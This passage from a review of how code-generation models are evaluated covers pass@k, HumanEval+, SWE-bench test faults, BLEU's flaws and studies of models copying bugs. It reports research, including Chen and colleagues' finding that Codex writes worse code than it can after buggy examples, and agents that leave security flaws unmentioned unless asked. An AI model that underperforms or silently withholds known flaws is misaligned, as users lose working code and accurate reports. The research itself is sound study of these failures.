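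For the 12-billion-parameter Codex, pass@1 was 28.8%, pass@10 was 46.8% and pass@100 was 72.3%. The higher figures apply only when someone can run the tests to find the program that works. Codex-S, a version with extra training on correct functions, produced at least one passing program among 100 samples for 77.5% of the tasks. When Chen and colleagues picked one of the 100 without running tests, choosing the program whose tokens were most probable on average according to the model, it passed on only 44.5% of the tasks. Pass@1 is therefore closer to the experience of a programmer who sees a single suggestion, while pass@100 suits a system that can test its own output.

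### HumanEval scores since 2021

In the experiments where Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks, the general language model GPT-3 solved none and GPT-J, an open model, solved 11.4%. Two years later, Liu and colleagues measured 88.4% for GPT-4 with one attempt per task. That left only 19 of the 164 tasks unsolved, too few to distinguish stronger models reliably.

Pass rates also depend on the set-up. The 2024 re-test of CodeBERTScore in the previous section reported 66.5% for GPT-4 on HumanEval, 22 points below Liu and colleagues' figure. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4, prompts or ways of extracting the code from the answer. Comparing models' pass rates across papers is therefore less reliable than comparing them within one experiment.

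Researchers still use the HumanEval tasks in 2026, often with a larger set of tests called HumanEval+. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), for instance, uses HumanEval+ to study how the wording of a prompt affects the code. For its most capable models, OpenAI has moved to benchmarks that require a model to change an existing software project.

### Wrong programs that pass

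Unit tests can misjudge code in the same two ways as BLEU. A wrong program passes if none of the test inputs exposes its bug, and a correct program fails if the tests check for something the problem description doesn't mention.

Problems in the APPS test set have 21.2 tests on average, but some have only two or three. Hendrycks and colleagues read every GPT-Neo program that passed on these problems. They found that 8 of the 12 accepted programs were wrong on problems with two tests, and 1 of 6 on problems with three. Many of these problems have only a few possible answers, such as "YES" and "NO", so a wrong program can pass by guessing.

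Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless reported a false-positive rate below 1% for problems with two tests. They divided the eight wrong programs that passed by 886, the number of two-test problems that GPT-Neo had not really solved. This is a fair estimate of how often a wrong program passes, but it doesn't show how much those programs inflated the model's score. GPT-Neo appeared to solve 12 problems and had really solved four.

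At the same error rate, a smaller share of a stronger model's accepted programs would be wrong. If it solved half of those 890 problems and 0.9% of its wrong programs passed the tests, only about four of its 449 accepted programs would be wrong. But a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to catch, since its programs may fail only on unusual inputs.

HumanEval has this problem too. One of its tasks asks for the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which doesn't preserve their order. The elements happened to come out sorted on the original test inputs, but they don't when both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`.

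Liu and colleagues found this error with EvalPlus, a system that adds tests to an existing benchmark. EvalPlus first shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing inputs, and asks it for difficult new ones. It then makes many variations of these inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It runs the reference solution and the candidate on every input, and the candidate fails if any of the outputs differ. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per task. (Liu and colleagues count 9.6 per task in the original, instead of 7.7, because four tasks compare the program with the reference on about 100 random inputs.)

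The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved with a single attempt, without random sampling.

| Model | HumanEval (%) | HumanEval+ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8 | 42.7 |
| StarCoder 15B | 34.1 | 29.3 |

GPT-4 passed the original tests on 145 tasks and the larger set on 125, so about one in seven of the programs that had seemed correct failed an added test. The extra tests also moved Phind-CodeLlama from behind ChatGPT on HumanEval to ahead of it on HumanEval+. Liu and colleagues concluded that too few tests can produce a wrong ranking. The evidence for this pair is modest, because Phind-CodeLlama leads by only six of the 164 tasks on HumanEval+.

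The choice of test inputs matters more than their number. When Liu and colleagues cut HumanEval+ to about 16 tests per task, GPT-4's score rose only from 76.2% to 78.0%. When they kept just enough tests to run every branch of the reference solution, the score rose to 86.0%, close to the 88.4% GPT-4 got on the original HumanEval. A test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault, because the program may still return the right answer for that input.

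Tests that detect mutants of the reference solution, such as a copy with `<` changed to `<=`, worked better. With those tests alone, GPT-4 scored 82.9%. The most effective single criterion was to keep tests that had caught other models' wrong programs, which lowered GPT-4's score to 78.7%.

EvalPlus takes its expected outputs from the reference solution, so an error in the reference would produce wrong tests. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of the 164 HumanEval references. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One date-checking function rejected 31 December 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets, and no original test revealed the error. The researchers rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before using them.

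A faulty reference is worse for a text-match metric. A program that copied the date function would get full marks on exact match and BLEU, while one that handled 31 December correctly would lose points for differing from the reference.

### Why more tests help and longer n-grams don't

Adding tests with valid inputs and right expected outputs can't lower a correct program's score, because the program returns the right output for every valid input. A wrong program returns a wrong output for at least one valid input, and each new test is another chance to find that input.

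Suppose a program fails on 10% of inputs, and the evaluator chooses test inputs at random. The program has a 73% chance (0.9³) of passing three tests, a 35% chance of passing ten, and about a 3 in 100,000 chance of passing 100. But a program that fails on only one input in 1,000 would still pass 764 random tests 47% of the time, which is why EvalPlus searches for difficult inputs.

Evaluators have no comparable way to improve BLEU. They could make it stricter by counting runs of up to eight tokens instead of four. On the even-numbers task from the first section, the wrong candidate ending in `== 1` would then drop only from 86.7 to 82.5. The correct `filter` candidate would drop from 22.0 to 0 because it shares no run of five tokens with the reference.

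Matching longer n-grams is a stricter test of resemblance to the reference, and the correct program resembles the reference less than the wrong one does. More text matching can't correct this because it never uses the program's output.

Most functions accept far more inputs than anyone could test, so passing the tests is evidence that a program works but not proof. Liu and colleagues would prefer formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program is correct for every input, but they considered it too difficult for arbitrary benchmark problems.

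### Correct programs that fail

Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that the APPS tests never reject a correct program, because so many people had already used them on the coding websites. That assumption is much less safe for tests that programmers wrote to check one particular change to a project.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses tests of this kind. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the repair, and has to edit the code to fix the problem. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. Others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model isn't given either set of tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

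The review missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. One task concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, the name the original programmer chose. The description doesn't contain this name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test checks what its code does. Such tests share the main fault of exact match, because a correct program can fail for using a different name from the reference.

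In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One of these tasks came from SymPy, a mathematics library, where the original programmer had fixed three problems in one change. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. According to OpenAI, models often fixed the described problem and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It selected tasks that a strong model often failed, and a faulty test is one reason for such failures. The 82 tasks are 16% of the 500, and the audit didn't cover the other 362. Even 16% is a serious problem when leading models are close to the maximum score. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit.

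Faulty tests can also favour a model that has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled from its training that the Django web framework had added a parameter with that name. OpenAI found that all the leading models it examined could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for at least some tasks. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

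OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, as in the older benchmark. Others check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete repairs can pass. Human reviewers chose insufficient testing as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while AI agents supervised by humans chose it in 4.1%.

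The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, which is so high that the model must have passed some broken tasks. Some of these passes probably happened because the tests check too little. For others, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the description omitted. The pass rate therefore contains errors in both directions, which may not cancel out.

Adding tests doesn't help when the existing ones are too strict, and it can make the problem worse if the new tests also check for details missing from the task description. The evaluator has to correct the test or add the missing requirement to the description. To avoid a similar problem with inputs in EvalPlus, Liu and colleagues wrote explicit conditions for 83 of the HumanEval tasks, such as "n must be greater than 0", and discarded any generated input that violated them. Otherwise a correct program could fail because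 it handled a meaningless input differently from the reference solution.

### What papers report in 2026

Some recent papers on Python code report only test results. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* evaluates every prompt by pass@1 on HumanEval+, with one sample per task. One sample is enough because the model always picks the most probable next token, so pass@1 doesn't have to be estimated from many samples. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) uses HumanEval+ and a version of MBPP with extra tests.

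Where CodeBLEU still appears, as in *PROBE* and *CONCUR*, it is often a secondary figure beside a direct check of whether the programs work.

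## Imitating code and giving programmers what they want

Code models are first trained to predict code that people have written, including its mistakes. Unit tests check what a program does, but a text-match score compares the model's output with more code that people have written. It is therefore poorly suited to finding cases where imitation doesn't give programmers what they want.

### Learning to predict the next token

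The imitation objective trains a model to give a high probability to each next token of human-written code. Chen and colleagues trained Codex this way on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub. At each position in a file, the model receives the preceding tokens and assigns a probability p to every possible next token. For a program of T tokens, the training loss is:

loss = −(1/T) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token T)]

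Training lowers the loss by making the tokens that programmers actually wrote more probable.

Suppose many programmers wrote the loop of the sum program from the earlier sections. 90% of them correctly wrote `i <= n`, and 10% wrote `i < n` by mistake. If a model gives `<=` a probability of p and `<` a probability of 1 − p, its average loss on this token is:

−0.9 × ln p − 0.1 × ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.9, where it is 0.33. A model that wrote the correct sign 99% of the time would have a higher loss, 0.47, and one that never made the mistake would have an infinite loss. The best possible imitator therefore makes the mistake exactly as often as the programmers did. Always choosing the most probable token would avoid the mistake here only because most of the programmers wrote the correct sign.

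The loss also doesn't account for what a token does in the program, and BLEU has the same fault. If a third of the programmers called the running sum `total`, a third `result` and a third `s`, the average loss on the name would be at least 1.10. That is more than three times the loss on the comparison sign, although only the sign affects the answer.

Training a model to imitate better code helps it solve more tasks. Codex-S is a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions, using the same kind of loss. Averaged over model sizes, Codex-S solved 6.5 percentage points more of the HumanEval tasks than Codex did with one attempt per task.

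### Why a text-match score misses the difference

Text-match metrics and the training loss both reward a model for writing what a programmer wrote, and neither involves running the program. The training loss scores the model's prediction of each token given the correct preceding tokens, while BLEU and exact match compare finished programs with human-written ones that were not in the training data. A lower loss therefore doesn't guarantee a higher BLEU or exact-match score.

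Suppose 100 programmers attempt the same task. Forty write an identical program with an off-by-one error, and the other 60 write six different correct programs, with ten programmers writing each. An evaluator picks one of the 100 programs at random as the reference. A model that always writes the faulty program has a 40% chance of matching the reference exactly, compared with 10% for a model that always writes one of the correct programs. The first model gets the higher score because it imitates the programmers better, even though its program is always wrong.

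If the evaluator removed faulty programs from the references first, the first model would never match and the second would match one time in six. Checking the references therefore prevents the worst outcome for exact match. BLEU would still give the faulty program a high score whenever the reference was written in a similar style.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in open-source Java projects. They gave each model the code before a faulty line and compared the line it wrote next with both the faulty line and the repaired one. In one case, the programmer had used the variable `p1` instead of `p2`, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

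GPT-4o reproduced the repaired line 151 times and the faulty line 152 times. If someone had turned these files into a benchmark before the repairs, exact match would have counted the 152 faulty lines as correct and the 151 repaired ones as wrong. GPT-4o would have scored 27.8%, almost the same as the 27.7% it gets with the repaired lines as references.

Across all seven models, 1,054 completions matched or were closer to the repaired line, and 1,043 matched or were closer to the faulty one. Adding up the counts for individual models gives 415 exact copies of the bug, or 40% of those 1,043, although the paper reports 44.44%. The exact copies are the firmest evidence because Guo and colleagues classified the other completions by text similarity without running them, so a correct line that looked like the bug could count as faulty.

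They take the copies as a sign that the models had memorised the buggy files. Some of the bugs may also be natural mistakes a model would make without having seen that file. In either case, a score based on the faulty line would reward the models.

Among the Codex models, better imitation came with more working programs. Chen and colleagues found that the loss on unseen code fell by about 9% each time the model doubled in size, while the share of HumanEval tasks solved with one attempt rose from 2.0% for the smallest model to 28.8% for the largest. Learning to predict code evidently teaches a model a great deal about writing code that works. A rising BLEU score may reflect that progress or a closer match to the references' style and habits, and the score alone doesn't show which.

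### Measuring with BLEU and optimising for it

Researchers can use BLEU to measure a finished model, or they can change the model to raise its BLEU score. The evidence about these two uses is not equally strong.

Chen and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of Codex's passing and failing samples overlap, which they said suggests that optimising for BLEU is not equivalent to optimising for functional correctness. The overlap supports that claim as worded, because the highest-scoring program will sometimes fail. But they trained Codex to predict tokens, not to maximise BLEU, so their experiment doesn't show what a model trained to maximise BLEU would write.

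Choosing among finished models by their BLEU scores is a mild form of optimisation. As earlier sections showed, it often works when the models differ widely in ability and can fail when they are close. Training directly on the score would make its faults matter more. In the bug-repair benchmark, a model could have outscored all three trained systems on the shorter functions by learning to return its input unchanged. Training for BLEU can reasonably be expected to produce more such behaviour, but this is an inference from the metric's known errors, not a result of the Codex experiment.

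### Choosing the most probable program

A model's own probabilities can help test how much imitation reveals about correctness. In the experiment from the previous section, Chen and colleagues picked one of 100 Codex-S programs without running tests by choosing the one with the highest mean log-probability. This is the average of ln p over the program's tokens, or the training loss with the sign reversed. By this measure, the chosen program is the most typical, token by token, of the code the model learned from.

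| Method | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| A single sample | 37.7 |
| The most probable of 100 samples | 44.5 |
| Any of 100 samples that passes the tests | 77.5 |

A program's probability is therefore some evidence of whether it is correct. One likely reason is that programs can be wrong in many different ways, so no single mistake is as common in public code as the usual correct solution. But for 33% of the tasks, the most probable program failed even though at least one of the 100 passed. Choosing by probability gained 6.8 points, compared with 39.8 for choosing with the tests.

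This comparison probably understates how useful the probabilities are for choosing correct code. The 37.7% seems to come from always taking the most probable next token, which already uses the model's probabilities. The paper also reports a single-sample result of 32.2% for Codex-S at the temperature used to generate the 100 samples. Starting from 32.2%, choosing by probability recovers 12.3 of a possible 45.3 points, or 27% instead of 17%.

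Averaging the log-probability over tokens matters because the total favors shorter programs. Suppose one program has 10 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, and another has 40 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each. The second has the higher mean log-probability (−0.11 compared with −0.22), but the first has the higher total (−2.2 compared with −4.2). Chen and colleagues found that choosing programs by the total could be slightly worse than choosing at random.

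They also tried using a second model, trained to write descriptions of code, to choose the program. They picked the one from which this model was most likely to produce the original task description. This worked better than choosing at random but worse than choosing by mean log-probability.

### Prompts with subtle bugs

If a model imitates the code it was trained on, it should continue good code with good code and faulty code with faulty code. Chen and colleagues tested this prediction on Codex by writing a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 HumanEval tasks. The bugs were of a kind common on GitHub, such as off-by-one errors, and the code usually ran without an error message but gave a wrong answer.

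One of the 30 tasks is to list the planets between two given planets. The faulty solution works if the first planet is closer to the Sun, but for Earth and Mercury it returns an empty list instead of Venus.

The researchers tested four versions of the prompt on each of 158 HumanEval tasks. The first version placed three correctly solved examples before the task description, and the second used three solutions with subtle bugs instead. The third had no examples. The fourth used the buggy examples and added an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs. No task appeared among its own examples.

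Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The instruction helped a little but didn't close the gap. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't state the pass rates.

Chen and colleagues call this misalignment rather than a lack of ability. They define a model as misaligned if it produces something the user doesn't want even though it can produce what the user wants and can tell the two situations apart. Codex wrote better code for the same tasks after correct examples, which is evidence of the first ability. There is less evidence of the second, because the researchers assumed, without testing it, that they could easily train the model to detect the instruction.

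They also considered whether the buggy examples had confused the model simply by being unlike its training data. They thought this unlikely to be a large factor because GitHub contains plenty of poor code.

Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, and the paper cites this as further evidence that the model was writing below its ability. This evidence is less convincing, since solved examples also show a model the expected format. The comparison between correct and buggy examples avoids this problem because both prompts contain three solutions.

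BLEU would barely register this failure, because a bug of one or two tokens costs only a few points in a longer function.

### Later experiments with faulty context

In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested how a bug in an unfinished program affects a model's ability to complete it. They reversed one operator in a HumanEval solution, for example by changing `+=` to `-=`, and cut the program off at a later line. CodeGen-2B, a model with two billion parameters, passed the tests 54.9% of the time when given the correct beginning, 3.1% with the faulty one, and 9.3% with no beginning.

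Part of that drop comes from the task itself, because the model could only add code after the bug, and sometimes no natural ending can repair it. In one remedy, Dinh and colleagues looked for the line whose tokens were least probable compared with a model's first choices, had a model rewrite it, and then completed the program. This raised the pass rate to 24.9%, which again suggests that probability carries some information about correctness.

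Two recent studies found similar effects in commercial systems:

- *Comment Traps* (2025) tested the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor with faulty code that a programmer had disabled by turning it into a comment. The assistants produced more defective code when such comments were present. An explicit instruction to ignore them reduced the defects by at most 21.84%.
- Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, placed wrong solutions earlier in a conversation with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Coding accuracy fell by 36% on average after five wrong answers that appeared to come from the model, and by 45% after a wrong suggestion from the user. They used only problems that each model had failed on its first try, so the drop may be different on easier ones.

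The closest recent counterpart to the Codex experiment concerns security flaws. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked coding agents, which can explore a project and edit its files, to write the missing part. The task stayed the same, but similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. An agent succeeded if the project compiled and a known attack no longer worked.

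GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of its attempts when the nearby code was secure, but in only 42% when it was insecure. The average drop across five agents was 35.4 percentage points. Warning the agents not to copy bugs, or reminding them about security in general, reduced the gap to between 11 and 32 points, depending on the agent. As in the Codex result, the instructions helped but did not solve the problem.

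Sun and colleagues also provide better evidence about what the agents can do. When they asked three of the agents whether their insecure code contained any bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average, but they rarely mentioned it without being asked.

The effect was much smaller when the agents didn't need the surrounding code. In a second experiment, the agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated insecure ones, which lowered their success rate by an average of 3.4 points compared with having no other applications nearby.

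These results fit the imitation explanation but can't establish it. After learning to predict code, current agents go through a lot more training, some of which rewards working programs. Programmers also often want new code to match the code around it, and an instruction to follow the project's style widened the security gap. An agent may therefore copy an unsafe pattern because of this later training rather than the original objective.

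Chen and colleagues expected the problem to persist or get worse as models grew. Evidence from outside programming partly supports this. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, and that larger models were no less affected. However, the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Reasoning doesn't seem to fully fix the problem in code, since Sun and colleagues ran all their agents with medium to maximum reasoning effort.

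### Useful code that fails its tests

Programmers also want more from generated code than for it to pass tests. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, asked 49 professional programmers to rate code that five models had written for HumanEval tasks. Each programmer saw the task, its tests, a reference solution and one model's program, but wasn't told whether the program passed.

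The programmers first judged whether the two programs did the same thing. They then used five-point scales to rate how useful the generated program would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to turn it into a correct solution like the reference. The analysis used ratings from 46 of the programmers.

Of the 77 programs that passed the tests, 75 had an average rating of at least "somewhat useful", as did 90 of the 213 that failed (42%). One failing program, which counted even and odd digits, needed only a call to `abs`, Python's function for removing a minus sign. This directly supports Evtikhiev and colleagues' argument that some failing programs are close to a solution.

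The researchers deliberately included many tasks on which test results and text similarity disagreed, so the 42% is not an estimate for everyday programming. Some of the 90 programs may also have seemed useful because the programmer missed the bug. The programmers' judgements of accuracy correlated only moderately with the test results (0.66).

Dibia and colleagues then compared several metrics with the usefulness ratings. They calculated edit similarity by dividing the number of single-character changes by the length of the longer program and subtracting the result from 1.

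| Metric | Correlation with usefulness |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.36 |
| Edit similarity | 0.48 |
| Passing the tests | 0.62 |
| Hybrid of tests and edit similarity | 0.70 |

The hybrid metric counts a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, adds the edit similarity, and limits the total to 1:

hybrid = min(1, pass + edit similarity)

The hybrid metric gives full marks to a program that passes the tests, however little it resembles the reference, and gives a failing program its edit similarity as partial credit. The paper describes the hybrid's correlation as 14% stronger than that of the tests alone, a relative increase in the coefficient. (It gives the tests' correlation as 0.62 in one place and 0.61 in another.) The share of variation explained rises from about 38% to 49%.

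### Similarity as a measure of editing effort

The hybrid sensibly limits text similarity to estimating how much work a failing program would save. Effort mattered a great deal to the programmers, whose ratings of usefulness had a correlation of 0.94 with their ratings of effort and 0.87 with their ratings of perceived accuracy.

Even for this purpose, similarity is a rough measure. Passing the tests had a correlation of 0.62 with the effort ratings, compared with 0.48 for edit similarity. A working program needs no editing. For a failing program, edit similarity accounts only for the typing, and a programmer may need much longer to find a wrong character than to replace it.

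Among the failing programs, those with low similarity were usually rated low for usefulness, while the ratings of those with high similarity were spread over the whole scale. A low score can therefore help identify failures that aren't worth repairing, but a high score is weak evidence that a failure is worth keeping.

On the even-numbers task, the correct `filter` program scores 1 on the hybrid metric. The wrong program ending in `== 1` differs from the 41-character reference in one character, so it scores 0.98. Unlike BLEU, the hybrid metric ranks the correct program higher, but only by 0.02.

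This becomes a problem when evaluators average the scores. If one model's programs all fail with an edit similarity of 0.9, its hybrid score is 0.9. Another model might pass 80% of the tasks and have an edit similarity of 0.4 on the rest, for a hybrid score of 0.88. The first model would rank higher even though none of its programs work. Reporting the pass rate and the similarity of the failures separately avoids this, and Dibia and colleagues recommend doing so when developers are trying to find out what a model gets wrong.

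Dibia and colleagues considered it fairly rare for a correct program to look very different from the reference, because programmers prefer familiar ways of writing code. The student solutions described earlier had 58 different structures for one short exercise, which suggests that this depends heavily on the task. The hybrid doesn't penalize correct programs for differing from the reference, but a failing program that uses another method would still score low, even if it needed only one small correction.

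The study also assumes that a programmer reads and repairs each suggestion. A program that almost works is less useful when an agent writes the code and nobody checks it closely.

Programmers also need code they can read, maintain and keep secure, and a short functional test measures none of these. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, describes one study in which automatic checks found style or maintenance problems in close to half of ChatGPT's solutions. In another study, Java code from four models had more "code smells", or signs of poor design, than professionally written solutions to the same tasks.

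*Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found that the smells in generated code correlate strongly with those in human-written code, and suggests that models learned them from their training data. The tasks may explain part of the correlation, since a complicated problem can lead both people and models to write complicated code. Whatever the cause, if the reference has the same smells, a text-match metric rewards a model for reproducing them and penalizes it for writing cleaner code.
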